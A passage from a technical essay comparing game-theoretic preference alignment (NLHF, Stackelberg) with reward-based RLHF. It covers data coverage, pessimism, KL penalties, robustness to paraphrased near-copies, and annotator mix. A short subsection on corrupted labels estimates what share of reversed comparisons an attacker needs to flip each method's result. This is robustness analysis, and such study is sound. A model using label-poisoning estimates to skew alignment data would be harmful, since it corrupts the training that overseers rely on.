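A preference model can also be combined with a different game. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) criticises NLHF's objective as pessimistic because it prepares for the worst possible opponent, and questions whether that is the right goal for a generative model. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) objects to NLHF's randomness, which can be undesirable when users need consistent answers.

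They keep the preference model and have the players move in turn. A policy called the Leader gives a response, and a second policy, the Follower, sees it and tries to give one that annotators would prefer. Without a KL penalty, the Leader has no reason to randomise, because the Follower can react to whatever response it actually gives. Its best choice is the response whose worst comparison is least bad:

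$$\arg\max_y\,\min_z\,P(y\succ z).$$

This depends only on the preference table, so the invariance argument also applies here, under the same premises. If there is a Condorcet winner, the Leader chooses it, as in NLHF. For the table of A, B and C, the Leader chooses A, and the Follower can do no better than choose A too.

The two methods differ when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 45% of annotators rank three new responses K ≻ L ≻ M, 30% rank them L ≻ M ≻ K, and 25% rank them M ≻ K ≻ L. K beats L with 70% of the votes, L beats M with 75%, and M beats K with 55%. NLHF gives K 50% of the time, L 10% and M 40%. The Leader always gives K, because K's only defeat, to M, is the narrowest of the three. The Follower replies with M.

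The Follower can also help an individual user whose taste differs from the majority's. If the three groups are equally large, NLHF gives each response a third of the time, so a user who asks three times has a 70% chance of seeing their favourite at least once. The Follower's replies go round the cycle from whichever of the three responses comes first, so the user is certain to see their favourite within three attempts.

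When the players move in turn, however, the method is no longer Smith consistent. Suppose three responses form a cycle with 90% majorities, and a fourth loses to each of them by 55 to 45. The worst result is 10% for each response in the cycle and 45% for the fourth. The Leader therefore gives the fourth response, although a majority prefers each of the other three to it. NLHF never gives it. The Follower would then give a response from the cycle, so the Leader's choice does the most harm when users see only the first answer.

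## What do game-theoretic methods need from finite data?

When labels are limited, the preference table that NLHF learns depends on how often annotators saw each pair, because the entries for rare pairs are noisy and those for missing pairs are guesses. This dependence disappears with unlimited labels. NLHF also needs to estimate more table entries than RLHF estimates scores, and its guarantee is stronger, since its solution must hold up against every possible opponent.

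### 99 scores or 4,950 probabilities

With 100 responses, an unrestricted preference model has to estimate 4,950 pairwise probabilities, while a Bradley–Terry reward model has only 99 free scores. Suppose annotators provide 99,000 labels, 20 per pair, and every pair is close to an even split. The preference model's standard error for each pair is then about 11 percentage points. If Bradley–Terry holds, the reward model can also use labels on other pairs, and each response appears in 1,980 comparisons, so its standard error for the same probability is 1.6 points. The preference model would need 50 times as many labels to match that.

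A reward model can even estimate preferences for pairs that nobody compared, but these estimates are unreliable when preferences don't follow Bradley–Terry. In the earlier cycle, each response beats the next by two to one. A reward model trained only on comparisons of the first response with the second, and the second with the third, predicts that 80% of annotators prefer the first to the third. The true figure is 33%. An unrestricted preference model would have no estimate for the missing pair, which avoids this error but doesn't help to rank the two responses.

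Real preference models generalise too, so these counts exaggerate the difference. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares how often a reward model and a preference model, trained from the same starting model on the same data, picked the better of two responses. With Llama 3 8B, the preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning pairs and the reward model on 87.8%, although the training data contained little reasoning. In the other three categories, their accuracies were within two percentage points of each other. At least in this test, the preference model didn't need more labels to do as well.

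### Testing every challenger

The larger difficulty for NLHF is which comparisons the data contain. Theorists usually measure coverage by the ratio of a policy's probability for a response to the sampling distribution's probability for it. The data cover a policy well if this ratio is never large. Three conditions are common:

- Single-policy coverage means that the data cover the target policy, which for NLHF is the equilibrium.
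- Unilateral coverage means that the data cover every pairing of the equilibrium with another policy.
- Uniform coverage means that the data cover every pairing of policies.

With π* for the equilibrium and μ for the sampling distribution, the coefficient for unilateral coverage is

$$C_{\mathrm{uni}}=\max_{\pi,\,y,\,z}\;\frac{\pi(y)\,\pi^*(z)}{\mu(y)\,\mu(z)}.$$

Suppose one of the 100 responses is a Condorcet winner and developers choose the pairs themselves. Unilateral coverage requires only the 99 pairs that include the winner, whereas uniform coverage requires all 4,950. Ninety-nine is no more than the number of free scores, but developers can't tell which 99 pairs they need until they know the winner. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, criticise unilateral coverage as circular for this reason.

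Single-policy coverage is not enough. Suppose annotators compare only responses Q and R, and split evenly. At least two populations could have produced these data. In the first, a third response S wins 30% of comparisons with Q and all comparisons with R, so always answering Q is an equilibrium. In the second, Q and R swap roles, so always answering R is an equilibrium. The data cover an equilibrium in both cases, but they don't show which population the annotators came from, and a policy of always answering Q would lose to S every time in the second population. The policy with the best worst case across the two populations gives Q and R about 29% of the time each and S about 43%, and it still wins only 41% of comparisons with its strongest opponent. More comparisons of Q with R would not help, because both populations split evenly on them.

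This problem would not arise if preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model. An even split between Q and R would then mean that they have equal scores, so S would do equally well against both and the developer could pick either. Without that assumption, the developer can't infer from Q's result against R how either would do against S.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves that the failure can persist for any amount of data. It constructs two preference tables and a sampling distribution that covers an equilibrium of each, with a coverage ratio of at most two. For any method and any number of comparisons, on at least one of the two tables some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for games among several agents, each with its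 own Bradley–Terry preferences, and shows that unilateral coverage is enough in that setting.

For general preferences, *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* also gives a sufficient condition that is weaker than unilateral coverage. For every policy, the data must cover some opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the best opponent does. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. The example with Q, R and S violates this condition, because the strongest opponent gives S, which annotators never saw.

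Ye and colleagues prove a 1/√n guarantee for a version of NLHF with a KL penalty, but the number of labels it requires grows in proportion to a coefficient much like the unilateral one. They doubt that this coefficient is manageable for language models. In one RLHF run by Anthropic, the tuned model's responses became, on average, more than e²⁵ (about 72 billion) times as likely as under the starting model. Because this ratio compares a single RLHF policy with its starting point, it is a concern for reward-based methods too. It probably overstates the difficulty for both game-theoretic and reward-based methods, because a model that generalises doesn't need to have seen each exact response.

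They address this by asking annotators for new comparisons throughout training, which also helps reward-based methods. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) proves that its algorithm can compete with any policy covered by the datasets it collects during training, if the algorithm fits the reward differences well in each round.

### Pessimism in reward-based methods

Even when Bradley–Terry holds, maximising a fitted reward can select the worse response. Suppose one response has beaten a baseline in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and another has won its only comparison with the baseline. Raising the second response's score always improves the fit, so it has no finite best-fitting score and ranks first. If its true win rate against the baseline is only 20%, this error occurs in one dataset in five, and a million more comparisons between the first response and the baseline would not make it less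 frequent.

A pessimistic method ranks responses by the lowest scores that are reasonably compatible with the data. At 95% confidence, the first response scores at least 0.30 points above the baseline, while the second could score as much as 2.9 points below it, so the method picks the first.

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that, in an example with four responses, the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward for every n above one, while the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The fitted reward converges on the reward differences that the comparisons measure well, but maximising it can select a response whose reward they barely measure.

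Pessimism also allows a reward-based method to compete with any policy that the data cover, even if that policy isn't the best overall. The data need not cover every challenger, because under Bradley–Terry a policy's average score doesn't depend on an opponent. When the rewards are linear in d features, the shortfall scales as √(d/n), and Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

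They suggest that RLHF's KL penalty works as a rough form of pessimism, because it keeps the policy near familiar responses. But the penalty may be too weak. Suppose a reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses is 0.1. Its error could be as large as 1 on a response that the reference policy gives 1% of the time, and as large as 10 on one that it gives 0.01% of the time. Yet a policy that always gives the rarer response has a KL divergence from the reference policy of 9.2, only double the 4.6 for a policy that always gives the more common one.

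*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* therefore adds a chi-squared penalty, which depends on the average squared ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old ones. In this example, the penalty grows a hundredfold when the possible error grows tenfold. The resulting method, χPO, changes DPO's loss by adding the ratio itself to each log-ratio. If Bradley–Terry holds and the policy class is rich enough, χPO can perform comparably to any policy the data covers, which plain DPO can't guarantee.

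### Jumps near a tie

Limited data also make NLHF unstable when a majority is narrow. In the example of A, B and C, 55% of annotators prefer A to B. If 100 randomly chosen annotators compare the two, B gets the majority about 16% of the time, counting a tie as half. When it does, B becomes the Condorcet winner in the sample, since it also beats C comfortably, and NLHF without a penalty switches from always giving A to always giving B.

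RLHF under equal sampling is much steadier. It ranks first the response with the most wins, and B's expected lead over A is 135 wins to 115 when annotators compare each pair 100 times. The chance that each method puts B first is roughly as follows, leaving aside the rare samples in which C beats A:

| Comparisons of each pair | NLHF | RLHF, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 96% |
| 300 | 4% | 99.9% |
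| 1,000 | 0.07% | practically 100% |

Two teams that each collect 100 comparisons per pair in the same way would get different answers from NLHF about 27% of the time and from RLHF about 8% of the time. So at this sample size NLHF is more sensitive to random variation in the data, even though its population limit depends less on the sampling distribution.

The table mixes two kinds of error. NLHF has sampling error, which disappears with more labels. RLHF is steady because its target differs from the majority's choice, and more labels bring it closer to that target. If we judge a policy by its win rate against its strongest opponent, always giving A guarantees 50%, while always giving B wins only 45% against A. With 100 comparisons per pair, NLHF falls short of 50% by 0.8 percentage points on average and RLHF by 4.8. With 1,000, NLHF's shortfall is below 0.01 points and RLHF's is 5. If the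 target were instead the highest Borda score under equal sampling, NLHF, not RLHF, would converge to the wrong answer.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) separates the two errors for reward-based methods in general. It writes the expected shortfall in reward as the sum of the population limit's shortfall, a term for the variance of the fitted parameters, and a smaller remainder. The proposed method uses an auxiliary preference model to reduce the variance. This makes better use of limited labels but leaves the population limit's shortfall unchanged.

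RLHF also has near ties. If developers draw C only 10% of the time, RLHF would rank A first with unlimited data, but by only 0.06 points. With 300 comparisons in total, it would rank B first about a third of the time.

A jump in the policy near a tie also lowers its win rate less than the size of the jump suggests. Detecting a 55% majority with 95% reliability takes about 270 comparisons, and detecting a 51% majority takes about 6,800. But a policy that picks the wrong side of a 51% majority still wins 49% of the time against the other response, only one percentage point below an even split. More generally, if every learned probability is within ε of the truth, NLHF's unpenalised policy has a win rate of at least ½ − ε against any opponent. Its guaranteed win rate can therefore improve steadily even while its most probable response keeps changing.

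### How much does the KL penalty help?

The KL penalty smooths these jumps. If the estimate of P(A≻B) falls from 0.51 to 0.49, A's probability under unpenalised NLHF drops from 100% to 0%. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, it drops only from 48% to 43%.

The penalty also makes coverage easier. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, point out that with scores or preference probabilities between zero and one, the optimal policy can make a response at most e^(1/τ) times as likely as the reference policy does, which is about 2.7 times for τ = 1 and 22,000 times for τ = 0.1. Data that cover the reference policy therefore cover every policy that could be optimal, including the opponent's best reply. Developers can fit a preference model and compute its penalised equilibrium directly, without added pessimism.

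Wu and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the optimal penalised objective grows in proportion to 1/ε. In earlier guarantees for general preferences, it grew in proportion to 1/ε². Under the new bound, a tenfold smaller error takes ten times as many comparisons instead of a hundred. The bound improves because the penalty adds curvature to the objective. Near the optimum, a small error in the estimated preferences changes the objective by only about the square of that error, and the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons.

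The same rate holds under Bradley–Terry, with much smaller constants. At τ = 1, apart from factors for coverage and the size of the model class, the theorem multiplies 1/ε by about 95,000 for general preferences and 120 for Bradley–Terry. At τ = 0.1, the multipliers are roughly 10³⁹ and 8 × 10¹⁰. These are upper bounds, so NLHF may need far fewer comparisons. But the guarantee has little practical value when the penalty is weak, which is when NLHF comes closest to the unpenalised equilibrium.

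Chen and Zhang extend the 1/n rate to games with any number of players. Unilateral coverage is circular because it requires the data to cover deviations from the equilibrium, which is unknown. They instead require the data to cover deviations from the reference policy, which developers know. Their analysis assumes that the learner observes noisy rewards directly, so it doesn't yet guarantee this rate for learning from comparisons. The constant in their bound also grows exponentially as the penalty weakens.

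The penalty that addresses the coverage problem also changes the policy that NLHF converges to. With τ = 0.1 and unlimited labels, NLHF's policy for A, B and C wins only 47.5% of comparisons with a policy that always gives A, which is 2.5 points below an even split. More labels would not remove this loss, and it is larger than the 0.8 points that unpenalised NLHF loses on average with 100 comparisons per pair. The penalty seems worth using mainly when there are many responses that the data barely cover.

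### Restricting the opponent

Pessimism is harder to apply to preferences than to rewards. Gupta, Fisch and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism*, give an example with three responses. The data show that the first always beats the second, but annotators never see the third. A pessimistic version of NLHF looks for the policy with the highest win rate when both the opponent and the unknown preference probabilities are as unfavourable as possible.

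If the policy always gives the first response, the opponent can give the third, which might win every time. The only sure protection against the third response is to give it too, since a response ties with itself. But if the policy always gives the third, the opponent can give the first, and the unknown probability might be in the first response's favour. The best compromise is to give each half the time, which guarantees a win rate of at least 25%. Pessimism in RLHF steers a policy away from unfamiliar responses, but here it leads the policy to give an unfamiliar response half the time.

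Gupta and colleagues propose limiting the opponent to policies that the data cover. In the example, the opponent can then use only the first two responses, and the solution is always to give the first. They prove that against any covered policy, the restricted solution wins at least

$$\tfrac12 - 2\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

of comparisons. Here C sets how loosely they define "covered", and ε bounds how much the preference models compatible with the data disagree, on average, about pairs from the sampling distribution. With C = 4 and ε = 0.0001, for example, the guaranteed win rate is 46%.

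This restriction brings NLHF's guarantee close to that of pessimistic RLHF without assuming Bradley–Terry, but the guarantee no longer rules out that another policy does better. If the third response were everyone's favourite, the restricted method would still choose the first, and only new comparisons could reveal the mistake. The restriction still seems reasonable when the dataset is small and fixed, because an equilibrium against unseen responses would rest mostly on guesses.

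### Corrupted labels

The guarantees so far assume honest labels. In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who can change a fraction ε of the comparisons in any way. They measure the damage by the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own strategy. With unlimited data, their methods keep the gap roughly proportional to ε under uniform coverage and to √ε under unilateral coverage. If 1% of comparisons are corrupt, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, before constants that depend on the game and the data. The same amount of corruption could therefore do much more harm under unilateral coverage, which is the weaker condition.

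These results concern games among several agents whose preferences follow Bradley–Terry with linear rewards, so they don't apply directly to NLHF. The example of A, B and C gives a rough idea of how vulnerable NLHF is to reversed labels. If each pair is compared 1,000 times and the wins match their expected numbers, an attacker can make B the Condorcet winner in the data by reversing 51 of A's 550 wins over B, or 1.7% of all labels. To make RLHF under equal sampling switch from B to A, the attacker must reverse 101 of B's wins over A, or 3.4%. Collecting more labels doesn't raise either percentage, so an attacker who controls a fixed share of the annotators is just as dangerous in a large dataset.

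## What happens when near-identical responses are added?

A larger preference dataset doesn't necessarily contain more distinct answers, since many of the added responses can be rewordings of old ones. Developers can find and merge exact repeats, but near-copies are harder to remove. Halpern and colleagues expect near-copies to cause more of the variation in learned scores as models get better at paraphrasing.

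If developers keep sampling from the same model and save every response, each answer's share of the responses approaches a fixed value. The shares can drift if developers add another model, filter the responses or remove exact repeats. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C equally often, but it has only four wordings each for A and B and never words C the same way twice. Its first 300 responses include about 100 of each answer. After the developers remove exact repeats, they have four versions of A, four of B and about 100 of C, so C's share has risen from a third to about 93%. More sampling would bring it closer to 100%.

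### One more paraphrase

This example uses the usual preferences (55% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 90% prefer B to C) and assumes annotators treat different wordings of an answer as interchangeable. The pool starts with four versions of A, four of B and one of C, sampled equally. Then someone adds a second wording of C.

| Pool | C's share | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | RLHF ranks first |
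|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 A, 4 B, 1 C | 1/9 | 0.533 | 0.522 | A |
| 4 A, 4 B, 2 C | 1/5 | 0.540 | 0.560 | B |

The extra paraphrase moves C's share across the 1/7 threshold at which RLHF switches from A to B, although no annotator has changed their mind. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, RLHF goes from producing A 1.6 times as often as B to producing B 2.3 times as often as A. Collecting more labels on either pool would not remove this difference. If the annotators' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, the extra paraphrase would not change the result.

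In this example, copies of C determine which of the other two answers wins. Copies can also make C itself win if they are slightly worse than the original. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that under the Borda count, if at least one voter prefers b to a, adding enough copies of b, each ranked just below it, will put b ahead of a. Suppose there is one version each of A, B and C, and nine copies of C are added that every annotator ranks just below C. C beats each copy every time, whereas B beats each copy only 90% of the time. C's Borda score is now 0.833 and B's is 0.829, so RLHF ranks C first even though majorities prefer both A and B to it. This happens only if annotators reliably notice the copies' small flaws. If they split evenly between C and its copies, C stays last however many copies there are.

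### A definition of robustness

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, define a property that rules out such switches. Let r be the scores learned from a pool of responses, and r′ the scores learned after adding a new response y′. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for every pool and every tolerance δ > 0, there is a distance ε > 0 such that whenever y′ is within ε of some response y in the pool,

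$$|r'(y)-r'(y')|\le\delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z)-r(z)|\le\delta \ \text{ for every } z \text{ in the old pool.}$$

So the copy must score about the same as the original, and adding it must barely change the other scores. The definition assumes the data reproduce the true preference probabilities, so it concerns the population limit. It is stricter than "independence of clones" from voting theory, which constrains only the choice of winner.

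Standard reward fitting fails the test. Procaccia and colleagues study the usual logistic loss with a small penalty on squared scores, which keeps the scores finite, and show that the fitted scores still rank responses by average win rate. They construct a population in which a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Response a has the highest average win rate, but adding an exact copy of c puts b first, because b beats c 64% of the time and a beats c only 45% of the time. At least one score must therefore have moved by some fixed amount, and no choice of ε can prevent this because the copy is at distance zero from the original. Their population has a majority cycle, but the table above shows that the leader can also change when there is a Condorcet winner.

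### Weighting by distinctiveness

The proposed repair gives less weight to responses that resemble others. It represents each response as a point in a space S, for instance by using an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. A response's weight is the share of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the pool:

$$w(y)=\frac{1}{|S|}\int_S \frac{\mathbf 1[\,y \text{ is a nearest response to } s\,]}{\text{number of nearest responses to } s}\,ds.$$

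The method then fits scores by minimising a weighted loss,

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large scores. This is the familiar loss with w in place of the sampling distribution. The scores therefore rank responses by a weighted Borda score, in which an opponent's importance depends on how much of the space it represents and not on how many neighbours it has.

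Suppose the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the pool has responses at three of its corners. The response at the corner between the other two gets a weight of 25%, and the others get 37.5% each. Suppose a near-copy of one of the 37.5% responses is then added 0.1 units from it, along the side towards the empty corner. The copy gets 39.5%, the original keeps 2.5%, and the other two responses together lose less than five percentage points. As the copy moves closer to the original, the pair's total weight approaches the 37.5% that the original had before the copy was added.

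Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's scores for two responses differ at most in proportion to the distance between them. A near-copy then has almost the same win rates as the original and takes most of its weight from the original, so the loss hardly changes. The proof bounds the shift in scores by a constant times √ε, where ε is the distance between the copy and the original, so halving the bound requires a copy four times closer. The constant grows as the smallest weight in the pool shrinks, so the guarantee is weakest for crowded pools, where it is most needed.

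The assumption about annotators can fail for ordinary text. Adding the word "not" to medical advice reverses its meaning, but a similarity measure that places the two versions close together would treat them as copies.

Even with a good similarity measure, the choice of space can change which response ranks first. For example, responses A, B and C might lie on a line at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. If the space runs from 0 to 1, C's weight is 35% and B ranks first. If it runs from −2 to 1, C's weight is 11.7% and A ranks first, even though the responses, the distances between them and the annotators' opinions are the same. The weights prevent paraphrases from changing the result, but developers still have to set the bounds of the space of possible answers, and they have no obvious way to do so.

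Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, raise this objection and add that close neighbours can get very unequal weights, like the 39.5% and 2.5% above. The weights also jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one. In the square, the original's weight falls towards zero as the copy approaches, then jumps to 18.75% when they coincide and split the region evenly. With unlimited labels, this matters little for RLHF because two near-copies have almost the same win rates, so only their total weight counts. With few labels, the unequal split could leave most of a cluster's weight on one response whose win rates are poorly measured.

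Their alternative was designed mainly for combining overlapping benchmark tests into one score. It draws a ball of fixed radius around each item and divides every point equally among the items whose balls contain it. If A, B and C are more than two radii apart and each answer's wordings nearly coincide, each answer gets about a third of the weight, however many wordings it has. The method doesn't require a boundary for the space, but someone has to choose the radius.

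Berriaud and Wattenhofer also show that two reasonable requirements conflict. The first is that a cluster's total weight barely changes when it gains a near-copy, and the second is that near-identical items always get near-equal weights. Their conflict shows up in a set with one isolated item and a tight cluster of three. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, repeatedly applying the first requirement gives the third a weight of 1/4 and the other two 1/8 each. If the three are equally far apart, symmetry gives them 1/6 each. Both clusters can be arbitrarily tight, so almost identical sets of items get quite different weights.

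Procaccia and colleagues tested their weights on descriptions of Paris written by GPT-4o mini, which also simulated the annotators. The descriptions focused on food, art or romance, and there were three types of annotator, whose rankings of these topics formed a cycle. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-copies of the food ones. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. Adding the near-copies changed the top-scoring topic from romance to art with standard fitting, but hardly changed the average scores with the weights. The simulated population closely follows the one in the proof, so the test shows that the failure can also occur with real text and a neural reward model. It doesn't show how often the failure happens, as Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that each generated response usually appears in only one comparison, while their theorem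 assumes many comparisons for every pair. They suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one response.

### Exact copies in NLHF

NLHF handles exact copies without weights. In the paraphrase example, A beats every wording of B and C, so NLHF without a KL penalty always answers A, however many wordings of C there are.

Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, state the general rule. Suppose a group of responses all have the same results against everything outside the group. The maximal lottery gives the group the same total probability as it would give a single member, and divides that total according to the contest inside the group:

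$$p(y)=p(\text{group})\times q(y),$$

where q is the maximal lottery for the group on its own. In the earlier cycle of K, L and M, NLHF gave K 50% of the time. If K came in three wordings that formed an even cycle among themselves, each would get a third of that, or about 17%.

This property is called composition-consistency. A second property, population-consistency, requires that if two groups of voters would each accept a certain lottery, the combined group would too. Brandl and Brandt prove that, under mild conditions, maximal lotteries are the only rule with both properties. The Borda count is population-consistent but, as the paraphrases of C show, not composition-consistent.

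### A near-copy that wins by a hair

If we add A′, a paraphrase of A that has the same results against B and C but beats A 50.1% to 49.9%, A′ becomes the new Condorcet winner and unpenalised NLHF moves all the probability from A to A′. If A′ lost to A by the same margin, A would keep all of it. Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies can shift a maximal lottery however close they are, and Berriaud and Wattenhofer call exact-copy properties "very brittle" because they give no guarantee once a copy is slightly noisy.

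But the pair's total stays at 100%, and users still get the same substantive answer. By contrast, adding a paraphrase of C, or even an exact copy, makes RLHF switch to a different answer.

If the copy's results against other responses differ from the original's by at most ε, and the old pool has only one equilibrium, the pair's total probability under NLHF approaches the original's old probability as ε shrinks. This is because replacing every use of the copy with the original in NLHF's policy for the enlarged pool gives a policy that still wins at least ½ − ε of comparisons with any policy on the old pool, so it is nearly an equilibrium there. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) notes that maximal lotteries are almost always unique, so the old pool usually has only one equilibrium.

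For example, suppose K has a paraphrase K′ that beats K 51% of the time and beats L 69% of the time, compared with 70% for K. NLHF then outputs K′ 51% of the time, L 10%, M 39% and K never. All of K's probability has moved to K′, but their combined probability has changed by only one percentage point.

Adding a near-identical response can change the totals a lot when the original contest was nearly tied. Suppose A beats B with only 50.5% of the votes, and a near-copy of A, called A′, beats A with 51% but loses to B with 49.8%. The three responses form a cycle, and NLHF gives B 59% of the time, A′ 29% and A 12%. The total for A and A′ is 41%, down from 100% for A alone. If the copy's result against B were within half a point of A's, it would at least tie with B and there would be no cycle. With the usual 55% majority for A, the copy could do almost five points worse than A against B without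 reducing the pair's total.

Near-ties also explain a negative result about elections in *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026). If a voting rule follows the majority whenever there are two candidates, it cannot guarantee that when a winner drops out, its near-copy wins instead. The proof uses a candidate who wins by a single vote. When there is a Condorcet winner, though, any rule that elects it meets a weaker requirement, that at least one of the two near-copies can leave the race without changing the outcome. Delemazure also examined Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure-skating judges, and found that the closer two candidates were to being exact copies, the less often removing one changed the winner.

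So NLHF's sensitivity to near-copies seems to matter less for the substance of its answers than for their style. If 51% of annotators prefer a slightly more flattering wording, unpenalised NLHF always uses it, and with limited data the choice between two such wordings may depend on chance.

A KL penalty smooths the choice between near-identical responses. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, NLHF gives A 55% of the time before a paraphrase is added. If the reference policy then divides A's third evenly between A and a paraphrase that beats it 51% to 49%, NLHF gives the paraphrase about 28% of the time and A about 27%. But the penalty can also make the result depend on the number of copies again. If the reference policy instead gives all four wordings equally often, the combined share of A and its paraphrase rises from 55% to 69%. Adding a paraphrase to the comparison data doesn't by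 itself change the reference policy, but training the reference policy on the same enlarged pool could.

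## How does the mix of annotators change the result?

Paraphrases do not change the annotators' preferences, but a different mix of annotators can change what every method converges to, including NLHF. The methods differ in how abruptly their results change and in which annotators benefit.

### Three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues argue that a change in the annotator population changes the result less sharply under NLHF than under RLHF. Their example has three responses, U, V and W, and three types of annotator. One type always prefers V to U, another always prefers U to W, and the last always prefers W to V. Each type splits evenly on the other two pairs. The V-over-U type makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and each of the other two types makes up 1/3 + ε/2.

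Everyone in the V-over-U type prefers V to U, and so does half of everyone else:

$$P(V\succ U)=\big(\tfrac13-\varepsilon\big)+\tfrac12\big(\tfrac23+\varepsilon\big)=\tfrac23-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

The same calculation gives 2/3 + ε/4 for both U over W and W over V, so the majorities form a cycle. Under equal sampling, the Borda scores are ½ + ε/4 for U, ½ − ε/4 for V and ½ for W. Without a KL penalty, RLHF therefore always gives U if ε is positive and V if it is negative. The whole policy switches when the V-over-U type grows past one third of the population.

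At NLHF's equilibrium, each of the three responses wins exactly half its comparisons with the policy. Let u, v and w be the policy's probabilities. U's gains against W must then cancel its losses to V, and V's gains against U must cancel its losses to W:

$$w\big(\tfrac16+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big)=v\big(\tfrac16-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big),\qquad u\big(\tfrac16-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)=w\big(\tfrac16+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{4}\big).$$

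So u equals v, and since the probabilities add up to one, u = v = 1/3 + ε/2 and w = 1/3 − ε. All three probabilities change smoothly as ε passes through zero.

Munos and colleagues conclude that the equilibrium is better aligned with the diversity of preferences. This is reasonable when the types are about equally common, but a growing group doesn't necessarily get more of what it wants, even though the equilibrium changes smoothly with the mix of annotators. If the V-over-U type grows to half the population, NLHF chooses W half the time and U and V a quarter of the time each, although members of that type have no opinion about W. W gains because it beats V, which has become a stronger opponent for U.

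The contrast with RLHF also depends on leaving out the KL penalty. With τ = 0.1 and an even reference policy, RLHF's probability of giving U falls only from 37% to 30% as the V-over-U type grows from 32.3% to 34.3% of the population.

### When a majority changes sides

NLHF can switch as abruptly as RLHF when there is a Condorcet winner. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with only two responses, both methods go from always giving the first to always giving the second as support for the second crosses 50%.

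With three responses, the two methods can switch at different points. In the example of A, B and C, 40% of annotators rank B ≻ C ≻ A. Suppose this group grows or shrinks while the other groups keep their relative sizes. Without a KL penalty, the methods give:

| Share ranking B ≻ C ≻ A | RLHF, equal sampling | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33.3% | A | A |
| 33.3% to 45.5% | B | A |
| Above 45.5% | B | B |

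At 45.5%, A still beats C with 54.5% of the votes, but it loses its majority over B and NLHF switches completely. RLHF made the same switch at 33.3%. Neither method is less sensitive to the mix in general. If a developer's annotators are near one of these thresholds, a small change in the mix can switch one method's result while the other's stays stable.

The smooth behaviour in the example of U, V and W requires a cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner with secure majorities, changing the mix doesn't change the result of unpenalised NLHF. Brandl and colleagues cite a review of 37 empirical studies, mostly of voting, which concluded that cycles occur but are probably not widespread. They also cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% with fifty. A prompt has far more than fifty possible responses, so cycles may be more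 common in preference data than in elections.

### Merging two groups

Suppose two teams recruit annotators from different countries, and both teams' data lead to the same policy. It would be odd if merging the two populations led to a different policy. Population-consistency, the voting property mentioned earlier, rules this out.

Maximal lotteries have this property for a simple reason. If a share λ of the merged population comes from the first group, then

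$$P(\pi\succ\pi')=\lambda P_1(\pi\succ\pi')+(1-\lambda)P_2(\pi\succ\pi').$$

A policy that wins at least half the time against every opponent in each group therefore does so in the merged population too.

The Borda rule also has this property when both groups use the same sampling distribution. A response's Borda score in the merged data is then the weighted average of its scores in the two groups, so a response that ranks first in both groups also ranks first in the merged data. But if the groups compare different pairs, RLHF can lose this property.

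For example, suppose two groups of annotators each follow their own Bradley–Terry model, and both score A 0.1 points above B. The first group scores B 3 points above C, and the second scores B only 0.1 points above C. Each group makes 1,000 comparisons. The first compares B with C 800 times, the second compares A with C 800 times, and each compares its other two pairs 100 times each. RLHF ranks A first when fitted to either group's expected results alone. In the merged data, A and B are each compared with C 900 times, but B wins 83% of all its comparisons and A only 58%, because most of B's comparisons with C come from the first group. RLHF now ranks B first, although both groups prefer A.

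NLHF still gives A, because a majority in each group prefers A to B and A to C, so a majority in the merged data does too, however much data each group contributes. This is guaranteed only when the winner is a single response. A mixture of responses that both groups accept can still fail in the merged data if the groups contribute different shares of the data on different pairs.

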